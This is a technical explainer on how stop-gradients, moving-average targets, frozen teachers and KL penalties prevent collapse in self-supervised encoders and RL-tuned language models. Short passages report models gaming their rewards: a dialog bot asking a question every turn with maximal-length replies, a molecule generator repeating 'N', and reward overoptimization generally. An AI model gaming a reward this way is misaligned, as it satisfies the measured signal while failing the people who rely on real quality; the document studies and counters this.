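# Frozen reference models, KL penalties and moving-average targets as protection against collapse

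## Collapse and the frozen copies used against it

Collapse occurs when training produces a model whose output satisfies the objective but carries little or no information about the input. It is a risk when a method scores a model only by comparing its outputs with each other or with those of a near copy. Joint-embedding learning, which trains image encoders without labels, uses a slowly updated copy of the network to help avoid collapse. Reinforcement learning from feedback, which tunes a language model to earn a high reward, also keeps a copy, usually a frozen one. The two copies look similar in code because each is a second set of weights that the optimizer does not update, but they serve different purposes and address different problems.

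### Two small cases of collapse

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify the image or find things in it. Joint-embedding methods make two altered versions of each image, called views, such as two different crops with the colours shifted in one. They train the encoder so that the vector for one view predicts the vector for the other. This is meant to make the encoder register what the image shows, but the encoder can also succeed by mapping every image to the same vector. Each view then predicts the other perfectly, but the vectors can't be used to tell a dog from a bridge.

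Optimizers find this solution easily. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, used a loss whose lowest possible value is −1, reached when the prediction and its target vector point in the same direction. When they removed one safeguard, the loss quickly fell to −1 and the outputs stopped varying from image to image. A classifier trained on those outputs scored 0.1%, chance level for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, even though the loss was at its minimum.

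The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a developer has many questions but no answer key, draws two answers to each question from a language model, and gives a reward of 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. This is a consistency reward, meaning that it rewards the model for agreeing with its own other answers instead of with correct labels. If the model gives its possible answers with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, two draws agree with probability $p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots$. A model split 60/40 between two answers gets an average reward of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A model that answers "7" to every question gets the maximum reward of 1, the same as a model that always answers correctly.

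Developers often take a majority vote over several sampled answers and train the model toward the winner. The winner is a pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct for training although no one has checked it. The labeller is the model that produces the pseudo-labels, and it may be the model in training, a frozen copy or a moving average. A verifiable reward instead comes from an outside check, such as a known answer or a program test, so "7" fails on every question whose answer is not 7.

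### Stop-gradient, target networks and moving averages

The safeguard that Chen and He removed was a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing the update. Suppose two outputs are $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, and the loss is $(a-b)^2$. Ordinary gradient descent raises $a$ and lowers $b$ until they meet. With a stop-gradient on $b$, the update only pushes $a$ toward 3. If both outputs come from the same weights, $b$ can still shift as a side effect, but the loss no longer pushes it directly toward $a$. The stop-gradient doesn't change the value of the loss, so any protection must come from the path that training takes.

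A target network is a separate, frozen or slowly updated copy of a network that produces the values the trained network must match. The device comes from deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Nobody can look that number up, so the network regresses on a value built partly from its own estimates:

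$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Each update to $Q$ also changes $y$. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) found direct Q-learning with neural networks unstable in many environments, and they attributed the instability to this loop. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues had already addressed the problem in the Deep Q-Network, a system that learned Atari games from screen pixels, by computing $y$ with a separate copy of the network. The copy gives the trained network a stable value to regress on. Lillicrap and colleagues wrote that this brings the problem closer to supervised learning, in which the right answers do not change during training. New value estimates take longer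 to spread, but they found that the gain in stability more than made up for the delay.

They also changed how the copy follows the network. Instead of copying the weights outright, they used a moving average (often EMA, for exponential moving average):

$$\theta_{\text{copy}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{copy}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{current}}$$

At $m = 1$ the copy stays frozen, and at $m = 0$ it is the current network. At $m = 0.99$ each step closes 1% of the gap between the copy and the current network, so after 100 steps the original weights still make up about 37% of the copy. Lillicrap and colleagues write $\tau$ for $1-m$, while some later work on images writes $\tau$ for $m$ itself, so a setting taken from one paper may need converting before it is used in another.

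That later work includes BYOL, a method for learning from unlabelled images introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020). The trained network receives one view of an image and uses a small extra network, called a predictor, to predict the vector that the target network produces for another view. The target network is a moving average of the trained one, with $m$ rising from 0.996 to 1. Grill and colleagues credit the idea to deep reinforcement learning and use it for the same purpose, to steady a network that learns from its own outputs.

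In Q-learning, the target network was there to prevent divergence. The value $y$ contains the reward $r$, which comes from the environment, so a network that gave the same estimate everywhere would generally fit those values badly. In BYOL, however, the target contains no reward or label, only the copy's output, so a constant vector fits it perfectly. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that their objective admits this solution, but report that training did not converge to it.

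### The KL penalty and the reference policy

In reinforcement learning on a language model, the policy is the model in training, seen as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the copy of the model from which training penalises divergence, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A moving reference is one that the developer updates during training. The usual objective is to maximise

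$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training set, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ gives to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that response. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is

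$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the objective averages it over prompts. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Take a question with two possible answers, "7" and "8". The reference gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and after some training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

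in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If an outside check pays 1 for "7" and nothing for "8", the average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.023, so the objective has risen from 0.6 to roughly 0.877 and the move was well worth making.

A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample responses from the policy and average the logarithm of the ratio, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A single sample can lower the penalty. In the example, each "8" contributes −1.39 because the policy now gives that answer less often than the reference did. The order of the two distributions also matters. Putting the policy first gives reverse KL, which heavily penalises the policy for often producing something the reference would hardly ever produce. Lambert describes this penalty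 as the most popular way to restrain reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model that training started from, though some developers use an earlier checkpoint of the same run.

The penalty grew out of KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from some prior behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. The pretrained weights initialized three networks: the one to be trained, a target network for Q-learning, and a frozen copy that supplied the original model's probabilities. The system therefore combined a moving-average target, which followed the trained network at $m = 0.99$ and produced values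 to regress on, with a frozen reference, which guarded against forgetting.

Jaques and colleagues wanted the network to retain what it had learned from real songs and to keep its samples varied, because they did not trust a handful of rules to define good music. A comparison run that used only the rules supported their doubts. The notes it chose had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original model, no better than picking at random among the 38 available actions. All the versions that used the frozen copy stayed closer to the data.

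Next, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on recorded conversations, rewarding them for things like cheerful users, long chats and asking questions. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and made every reply the maximum length. In one sample conversation, it began its replies to two quite different messages with the same odd sentences. With the penalty, it wrote plausible English that tended to be polite and cheerful. Human raters preferred the penalised bots.

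In the same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, a large pretrained language model, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They gave the penalty three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, favouring policies that spread probability over many responses. It also keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, human raters judged only the style, so the task relied partly on the penalty to encourage coherent, on-topic text. When they left the penalty out of a test that used an automatic sentiment score as the reward, two sampled continuations of one passage began with the same string of garbled words.

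These samples look like collapse, and some may be, but the penalty was meant to address broader concerns. One was overoptimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off or falls. Another was diversity loss, in which the policy's probability concentrates on a few answers or solution methods. Either can occur in a model whose responses still depend on the prompt. For example, a model can write a different essay for every question and still earn higher rewards than the essays' quality justifies.

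### Supplying a target and limiting movement

BYOL's target network supplies the vectors that the trained network learns to match, so BYOL can't train without it unless something else supplies them. Reinforcement learning can continue without the reference policy because the reward comes from elsewhere, but there is then no limit on how far the policy may move. If the reward is the same for every response, the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference, whereas BYOL learns without any reward.

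A target network supplies the outputs that the model in training learns to match, whereas a reference policy limits how far that model moves. When a language model trains on its own majority votes, the model that produces the votes therefore corresponds to the target network. A run may have a frozen reference policy and still take its pseudo-labels from the policy being trained.

*Run Away From Your Teacher* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2020) proved that BYOL's loss is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of two terms. One measures disagreement between the predictions for two views of an image, and the other the distance between the trained network's prediction and the moving average's output. The second term closely resembles a limit on movement. When Shi and colleagues reversed its sign, so that training pushed the network away from the moving average, accuracy on a small image benchmark was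 71.3%, against 69.2% with the original sign. Without the predictor, both versions did worse than an untrained network. This was a small test, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness to the copy alone keeps the vectors informative.

Protection against collapse can be dynamics-based or objective-based. In dynamics-based protection, the collapsed solution still scores best or equal best, but the update rule tends not to reach it. BYOL is the standard example. Its loss has no term against constant outputs, and Grill and colleagues hypothesise that its combined updates to the two networks do not descend any single loss. In objective-based protection, a change to the objective makes the collapsed solution score worse. Contrastive learning, for example, also requires different images to have different vectors, which a constant encoder cannot produce. Jaques and colleagues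 also changed the objective in a second experiment with *Sequence Tutor*, on generating drug-like molecules. They noticed that the model could exploit the reward by repeatedly producing the simple molecule "N", so they added a penalty for very short sequences.

The KL penalty is hard to classify as a protection against collapse. It is a term in the objective, so it might make a constant answer score worse than an informative one, depending on the penalty's size relative to the reward for agreement. It also uses a frozen copy, as some target networks do, but that copy doesn't produce targets for the policy to match. A developer who rewards a model for agreeing with itself and penalises divergence from the starting model needs to know whether the penalty protects against collapse as stop-gradient and a target network do in joint-embedding learning, or the run needs other protection.

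## How stop-gradient and moving-average targets keep embeddings from collapsing

BYOL and SimSiam (Chen and He) usually learn useful vectors even though a constant output would satisfy their objectives. Whether they do depends on the predictor, the stop-gradient, the moving average and ordinary training settings, and bad choices can still cause collapse.

### One training step in each method

SimSiam is the simpler method. A step starts with an image, say a photograph of a dog, and makes two views of it, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One encoder $f$ turns them into vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$. The predictor $h$, a small two-layer network, then turns $z_1$ into $q_1$ and $z_2$ into $q_2$. The loss compares each prediction with the vector for the other view:

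$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(q_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(q_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big)$$

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and sg marks the stop-gradient. The first term treats $z_2$ as a constant, so the gradient flows from $q_1$ back through the predictor and the encoder's processing of $x_1$. In the second term, it flows back from $q_2$ in the same way. The encoder therefore learns from both views, but no gradient reaches it through the targets. The optimizer then updates $f$ and $h$.

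BYOL uses two networks. The trained network has an encoder, a projector that compresses the encoder's output, and a predictor. The target network has its own encoder and projector but no predictor. The loss is the squared distance between the trained network's prediction from one view and the target network's vector for the other, after both are scaled to length 1. BYOL then repeats the comparison with the views swapped. The optimizer changes only the trained network, and then a moving average updates the target network. After training, Grill and colleagues keep only the trained encoder.

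If $m = 0$, the target network is the current network with a stop-gradient, so Chen and He describe SimSiam as BYOL without the moving average.

### What happens when a part is missing

Adding the stop-gradient to the collapsed SimSiam setup described earlier, with every other setting the same, raised the classifier's ImageNet score from 0.1% to 67.7%.

Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverges can score the same. Chen and He therefore also scaled each output vector to length 1 and measured the standard deviation of each coordinate across images. If the vectors are spread evenly in all directions, this is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, or about 0.022 for SimSiam's 2,048. The standard deviation stayed near this value with the stop-gradient and fell to zero without it. The check takes little enough compute to use throughout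 training.

The stop-gradient doesn't protect a model by itself. When Chen and He kept it but removed the predictor, accuracy again fell to 0.1%. Without a predictor, the stop-gradient exactly halves the combined gradient of the loss's two terms, so training moves in the same direction at half the speed. With a predictor whose random weights were fixed, accuracy reached only 1.5%, but the loss stayed high, so the model had failed to train rather than collapsed.

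A moving average doesn't protect a model by itself either. BYOL without its predictor, but with its target network, scored 0.2%. With the predictor in place, Grill and colleagues varied $m$ and trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the data:

| Starting value of $m$ | Target network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | random weights, never updated | 18.8% |
| 0.999 | moving average | 69.8% |
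| 0.99 | moving average | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | moving average | 68.4% |
| 0 | copied at every step | 0.3% |

In the moving-average runs, $m$ rose from its starting value toward 1. The result at $m = 1$ is surprisingly good, since a classifier on the random network's outputs scored only 1.4%. The trained network learned better representations than the nearly useless vectors it was trained to predict, and this observation led to BYOL. The frozen target also discourages collapse, because a constant output can't match vectors that differ from image to image. However, the target never improves, which limits what the trained network can learn from it.

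The figure for $m = 0$ is less certain, because Grill and colleagues report 5.5% elsewhere in the same paper for what appears to be the same arrangement. Both figures mean that training failed, yet SimSiam also uses the current network as its target and works. At least part of the difference comes from how fast the predictor learns. When Grill and colleagues doubled the predictor's learning rate at $m = 0$, accuracy rose to 62.8%, and at ten times the normal rate it reached about 67%. Raising the projector's rate by the same factor lost most of this gain. A moving average is therefore unnecessary for avoiding collapse if the predictor learns quickly enough, although BYOL with one still did better, at 72.5%.

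Grill and colleagues hypothesize that the predictor helps prevent collapse because, if it is always the best available, discarding information can't reduce the predictor's error. Suppose the target vectors are +1 for dogs and −1 for bridges. If the trained encoder distinguishes the two, the best possible predictor makes no error. If the encoder maps everything to one value, the best prediction is 0 and the average squared error is 1. The moving average would help by changing the targets slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. The hypothesis leaves open how far a real predictor can lag before the protection fails.

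### A model small enough to solve

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) derives the training dynamics for networks that only multiply their inputs by matrices. The main points already appear when each matrix is a single number.

Let an image be a number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each view add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The encoder multiplies its input by $u$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. The target network multiplies its input by $\tau u$, so $\tau$ is the ratio of the target's weight to the encoder's, not the moving-average coefficient. The loss is half the average squared difference between prediction and target. The encoder has collapsed when $u = 0$, because it then outputs 0 for every image.

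Suppose first that there is no stop-gradient and the target is the current encoder, so $\tau = 1$. Gradient descent then changes $u$ at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -u\left[(1-p)^2 + \sigma^2(1+p^2)\right]$$

The bracket is positive whenever the views differ, so $u$ always shrinks toward zero. With the stop-gradient the rate is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = p\,u\left[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)\,p\right]$$

and this can be positive. Take $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $p = 0.4$ and $\tau = 1$. Without the stop-gradient $u$ changes at a rate of $-0.65u$, and with it at $+0.2u$. The loss is the same in both cases. What differs is that the ordinary gradient also counts the benefit of making the target smaller, and that benefit outweighs everything else.

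Removing the predictor is the same as setting $p = 1$. The rate is then $-0.5u$ without the stop-gradient and $-0.25u$ with it, so the encoder still shrinks with the stop-gradient, but at half the speed. This matches what Chen and He found for the full network.

The predictor learns too, and so does the effect of weight decay, a standard device that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Tian and colleagues showed that weight decay gradually brings the encoder and the predictor into balance, so that $u^2$ approaches $p^2$ when both learn at the same rate. Once that has happened, a single equation describes the system:

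$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\left[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)\,p\right] - w\,p$$

Here $w$ is the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step, divided by the learning rate. In one of their simulations, the learning rate was 0.01 and decay removed 0.0004 of each weight per step, so $w$ was 0.04. Many optimizers automatically multiply the weight-decay setting by the learning rate, so for them $w$ is the setting itself.

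In the full analysis, $p$ is one eigenvalue of the predictor, the factor by which it stretches vectors along one direction. Each direction can carry a different feature of the image and follows its own copy of the equation. Tian and colleagues separated the directions by assuming that the data and the noise are equally spread in all directions, that the predictor is a symmetric matrix, and that the target's weights are always a multiple of the encoder's.

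### When the model collapses

To find where $p$ can settle, set its rate of change to zero. One solution is $p = 0$, which is collapse. If $w$ is small enough there are two more:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{\tau \pm \sqrt{\tau^2 - 4w(1+\sigma^2)}}{2(1+\sigma^2)}$$

With $\tau = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $w = 0.1$, these are about 0.12 and 0.68. The rate of change at a few starting values shows what each one means:

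| Starting $p$ | Rate of change | Where $p$ ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 0.20 | +0.010 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | −0.191 | 0.68 |

If $p$ starts above about 0.12, it settles at about 0.68 and the direction keeps its information. If it starts below 0.12, weight decay removes more than learning adds, and $p$ falls to zero. This threshold rises with the weight decay $w$, and is only about 0.010 at $w = 0.01$. When $w$ exceeds $\tau^2 / [4(1+\sigma^2)]$, which is 0.2 here, the upper solution disappears and every starting value leads to collapse.

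Collapse therefore remains a stable solution even with the predictor and stop-gradient, so a direction that has collapsed stays collapsed after small disturbances. Whether a direction collapses depends on the starting weights and the settings. Because each direction has its own $p$, a network may lose some features and keep others, and a check for completely constant outputs would miss this partial collapse.

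Tian and colleagues tested the theory by computing the predictor instead of training it. Their method, DirectPred, measures how strongly the encoder's outputs vary in each direction and sets the predictor's eigenvalue there to roughly the square root of that variation, as the equations predict. On ImageNet it scored 72.4% after 300 epochs, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. When they changed the formula to give weak directions an eigenvalue of zero, accuracy fell sharply, as expected if those directions could no longer escape collapse. Results on real networks follow the linear theory quite well, though it has been solved only for a predictor far simpler than the usual one.

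Removing weight decay altogether doesn't solve the problem, because the gap between $u^2$ and $p^2$ then stays at its initial value, and the predictor can learn while the encoder learns too little. On STL-10, a small set of images in ten categories, BYOL with a linear predictor scored 70.6% without weight decay and 74.5% with it. Grill and colleagues found that their full-sized networks diverged without weight decay.

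### How fast the predictor and the target should move

Collapse is less likely when the predictor learns faster than the encoder. Tian and colleagues showed that, without weight decay, training avoids collapse if $u^2$ starts above $p^2$ divided by the ratio of the predictor's learning rate to the encoder's. A higher ratio makes this condition easier to meet. But if the ratio is very high, the predictor does nearly all the adjusting and the encoder hardly changes.

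When Tian and colleagues solved for the best linear predictor at every step, they got 40.7% accuracy on STL-10, against 74 to 75% when gradient descent trained the predictor. This conflicts with Grill and colleagues' view that the predictor should always be close to the best available. Grill and colleagues had tried a similar replacement on ImageNet, without a moving average, and got 52.5%. They took this as support for their view because the network had not collapsed completely. Both results fit a narrower claim, that a predictor which adapts quickly helps to prevent total collapse but one that is optimal at every step leads to poor learning.

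Tian and colleagues describe the moving average as an automatic curriculum. Early in training, the encoder's weights grow quickly and the copy lags behind, so $\tau$ is small. Ignoring weight decay, $p$ then moves toward $\tau/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.2 when $\tau = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. As the copy catches up, this value rises to 0.8. The low early value gives the predictor and encoder time to align, so that the predictor stretches the same directions along which the encoder's outputs vary.

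How much the moving average matters depends on the predictor. On STL-10, Tian and colleagues found that removing it lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 72.9% with an ordinary linear predictor, but from 75.1% to 36.6% with a predictor forced to be symmetric. Raising the predictor's learning rate restored accuracy in the symmetric case.

A slower target is not always safer. In the worked example, when $\tau$ is 0.5, collapse becomes unavoidable at any $w$ above 0.05, instead of 0.2. With $w = 0.1$, the direction would therefore shrink for as long as the target lagged that far behind. Accuracy in BYOL's sweep also fell when $m$ went from 0.99 to 0.999.

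### Collapse after a good start

In the linear model, the danger is mainly at the start of training. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a collapse that comes later, after the model has learned its task. The paper uses a simplified setup with no network. Each class of images has a label vector, each image has its own vector, and all of these vectors can move freely. Training pulls each image's vector and its class's label vector together. Because the label vectors can move too, all the vectors could meet at one point, where the loss would be zero.

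If every image belongs clearly to one class, this doesn't happen. Each class settles at its own point, and nothing pulls different classes together. The outcome changes when some images can't be classified consistently, perhaps because the labels are wrong or the network can't tell them apart. Yao and colleagues call these samples frustrated and model them as images that are pulled toward every label at once. If they make up a fraction $r$ of the data, a label vector $v_i$ can only be at rest when

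$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar{v}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of all the label vectors. For any $r$ above zero, the only solution is that every label vector equals the average. The ambiguous images act as weak springs that slowly pull the classes together.

With many images per class, the model fits the clear images at a rate that doesn't depend on $r$, while the classes merge at a rate proportional to $r$. If 5% of the images are ambiguous, merging is about 20 times slower than fitting. Yao and colleagues saw the same two stages when they trained standard image networks with movable label vectors on handwritten digits and small photographs. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling, so a developer who checked only the loss, or only the first part of the run, would have missed the decline.

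They then added a stop-gradient and a projection matrix $W$ that acts as a predictor. Without the stop-gradient, they proved that the label vectors still converge to a single point whenever $r$ is above zero. With it, the labels can stay apart in directions where $W^2$ has the eigenvalue $1-r$, provided they average to zero there. For $r = 0.05$, $W$ multiplies vectors in those directions by about 0.975. The vectors of the clear images then sit slightly farther out than their labels, which exactly offsets the inward pull of the ambiguous images. In the digits experiment, the smallest distance between two labels levelled off at a positive value, and accuracy stayed high.

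The stop-gradient makes these separated solutions possible but doesn't remove the collapsed one. Yao and colleagues note that random variation between batches can still occasionally push a run into collapse, especially a long run, and their comparison on digits used single runs of 200 epochs. They also left out weight decay and moving averages, which are central to Tian and colleagues' account. Even so, both models collapse because of an error that the network can't remove by learning and can only reduce by making its outputs smaller or more alike. Without that error, as in the one-number model when the views are identical and $p = 1$, prediction is perfect at every value of $u$ and nothing drives the encoder to zero.

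### Drive against decay

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, studied joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. These hide part of an input and train a network to predict the vector that a target encoder gives for the hidden part or the whole. The analysis starts at the collapsed state, with encoder and target weights at zero, and asks whether a small disturbance grows or dies away. For each direction there are two opposing effects. The drive $\gamma$ comes from the target and pulls the encoder's weights up, while the decay, written $\delta$ here, comes from the cost of large predictions and pushes them down. Without weight decay, the direction escapes from collapse when

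$$\mu = \frac{\gamma}{\delta} > 1$$

In the one-number model, the drive is $p$ and the decay is $(1+\sigma^2)p^2$, so their ratio is $\mu = 1/[(1+\sigma^2)p]$. A predictor with small weights makes this ratio large, because halving $p$ halves the drive but cuts the decay to a quarter. De Melo Costa and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small predictor. They tested this on more than 800 configurations of a simple JEPA for tabular data. Among the configurations that hid little of the input, average accuracy, normalised within each dataset, was 0.87 with small predictors and 0.59 with large ones.

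This advice to start with a small predictor works only if weight decay is weak enough for the predictor's size, which is why a direction collapsed in the worked example above when $p$ started too low. With weight decay, a direction escapes collapse only if $\mu > 1 + w/\delta$. For $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $w = 0.1$, a predictor at $p = 0.2$ has $\mu = 4$, which is above the required 3, so the direction escapes. At $p = 0.05$, $\mu$ is 16 but would have to exceed 33. The condition holds only for $p$ between about 0.12 and 0.68, the same two values that Tian and colleagues' equation gives.

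The two analyses reach different conclusions about the moving average. In *Drive vs. Decay*, the target's speed affects how fast a direction grows or collapses, but it can't change which of the two happens as long as the drive is a real number. With $\mu = 2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, for instance, making the target follow 100 times more slowly cuts the growth rate from about 0.148 to 0.009, but the direction still grows. De Melo Costa and colleagues attribute the difference to Tian and colleagues' assumption that the target's weights are always a multiple of the encoder's, which they say is accurate only when the target follows almost instantly.

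Their own result holds only near the collapsed state and treats the predictor as fixed. The predictor does barely move there, because its gradient shrinks with the square of the encoder's weights. Later in training it has to track changing targets, which may be why BYOL failed when the target was an exact copy. Until an analysis covers both stages, the measured sweeps are a better guide to choosing $m$ than either theory.

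De Melo Costa and colleagues also use the ratio to estimate how much information survives. They count the directions with $\mu$ above 1 at the start of training and compare the number with the effective rank of the trained vectors, a measure of how many independent directions the vectors use. The correlation was about 0.91 on two of the three tabular datasets and 0.62 on the third.

ResidualPred is a predictor designed for transformers that begins by passing its input through almost unchanged. When features are hidden instead of having noise added to them, and several of them rise and fall together, much about the hidden ones can be predicted from the visible ones. The drive can then exceed the decay even when the predictor changes nothing. In the one-number model, the decay would exceed the drive at the start, because a predictor at $p = 1$ has $\mu$ below 1. On a 100-category subset of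 ImageNet, ResidualPred raised accuracy from 37.1% to 42.7%. Freezing it at its starting weights caused collapse, so its gains depend on the predictor continuing to learn. The proof covers only linear networks, and on images, measurements taken at the start of training did not distinguish the better predictor from the standard one.

The same experiments show that a low loss can be misleading. On two of the tabular datasets, in the settings where the standard predictor should have been safest, it reached an average loss of 0.000, but its vectors had lost most of their variety and its test accuracy was only 28.2%. ResidualPred finished with a higher loss, 0.457, and a higher accuracy, 43.3%.

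### A teacher frozen before training begins

The methods so far all train against a target that changes with the model. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the target fixed for video. They compared their method, SALT, with V-JEPA 2, a family of video encoders that learn by predicting hidden regions and use a moving average as the target, or teacher.

SALT first trains a teacher network to reconstruct the missing pixels of partly hidden videos. The teacher can't succeed with a constant output because the target pixels come from the data. The second stage freezes the teacher and trains a new encoder, the student, together with a predictor to match the teacher's vectors for the hidden regions. SALT needs no stop-gradient or moving average because the teacher's weights don't change during this stage.

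Li and colleagues trained a teacher with 300 million parameters on 3.6 million videos and used it for students of several sizes. They also trained two V-JEPA 2 models on the same videos. The scores below are accuracies on Something-Something-v2, a test of recognising movements:

| Encoder size | SALT | V-JEPA 2, same videos | V-JEPA 2, original larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 74.9% | 68.2% | 73.7% |
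| 600 million | 75.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| 1 billion | 76.2% | not trained | 75.3% |

The differences were smaller on Kinetics-400, where a model can recognise many activities from appearance alone, but SALT was ahead at every size. Including the computing used to train the teacher, the one-billion-parameter student used about 36% as much computing as the corresponding original V-JEPA 2 model.

Freezing the teacher also made the loss useful for judging a run. Across checkpoints of students with the same teacher, the training loss accounted for about 95% of the variation in accuracy on later tasks. Losses from different points in the run can be compared because the targets stay the same, so a lower loss means the student matches them more closely. With a moving teacher, the loss can also fall because the targets have become easier to predict, and they are easiest at collapse. The teacher's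 own loss, however, did not predict how good its students would be.

SALT protects against collapse through its objective instead of its training dynamics. A constant output gives a high loss regardless of the predictor's learning rate or the strength of weight decay. VICReg and LeJEPA also penalize collapse, but they do so by adding a term to the loss.

BYOL's random target was also frozen and led to an accuracy of only 18.8%, but SALT's teacher had already learned something about videos before Li and colleagues froze it. The teacher didn't have to be especially good. Students generally outperformed their teachers, and the best two-billion-parameter student learned from the 300-million-parameter teacher rather than from a larger one. The best split of 240,000 total training steps used only 40,000 to train the teacher. However, a student whose teacher was trained only on still images from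 ImageNet did no better than V-JEPA 2, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain what makes a good teacher. For now, the practical way to choose one is to train students from several candidates and compare the students on the tasks that matter.

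## Working out how much change a KL penalty permits

A KL penalty is easier to analyse than a stop-gradient because it is part of the objective. If the reward for each response is fixed, a short formula gives the best policy for any penalty strength. A consistency reward changes as the policy changes, so it needs a separate calculation.

### The best policy for a fixed reward

Take a single prompt and let $r(y)$ be the reward for response $y$. Multiply each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

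$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

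The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes what the reference would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Training approximates this posterior through variational inference. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight, and $\beta = 0.1$ has the same effect as counting the evidence ten times.

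For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.01, and its reward is higher by 1 than that of every other answer. Its probability under the best policy is then:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
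| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

A penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ keeps the policy near the reference, while $\beta = 0.1$ lets an answer that the reference gave 1% of the time replace nearly all others. Only the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ matters, so doubling both the gap and $\beta$ has no effect. Two answers that earn the same reward keep the proportions they had under the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$.

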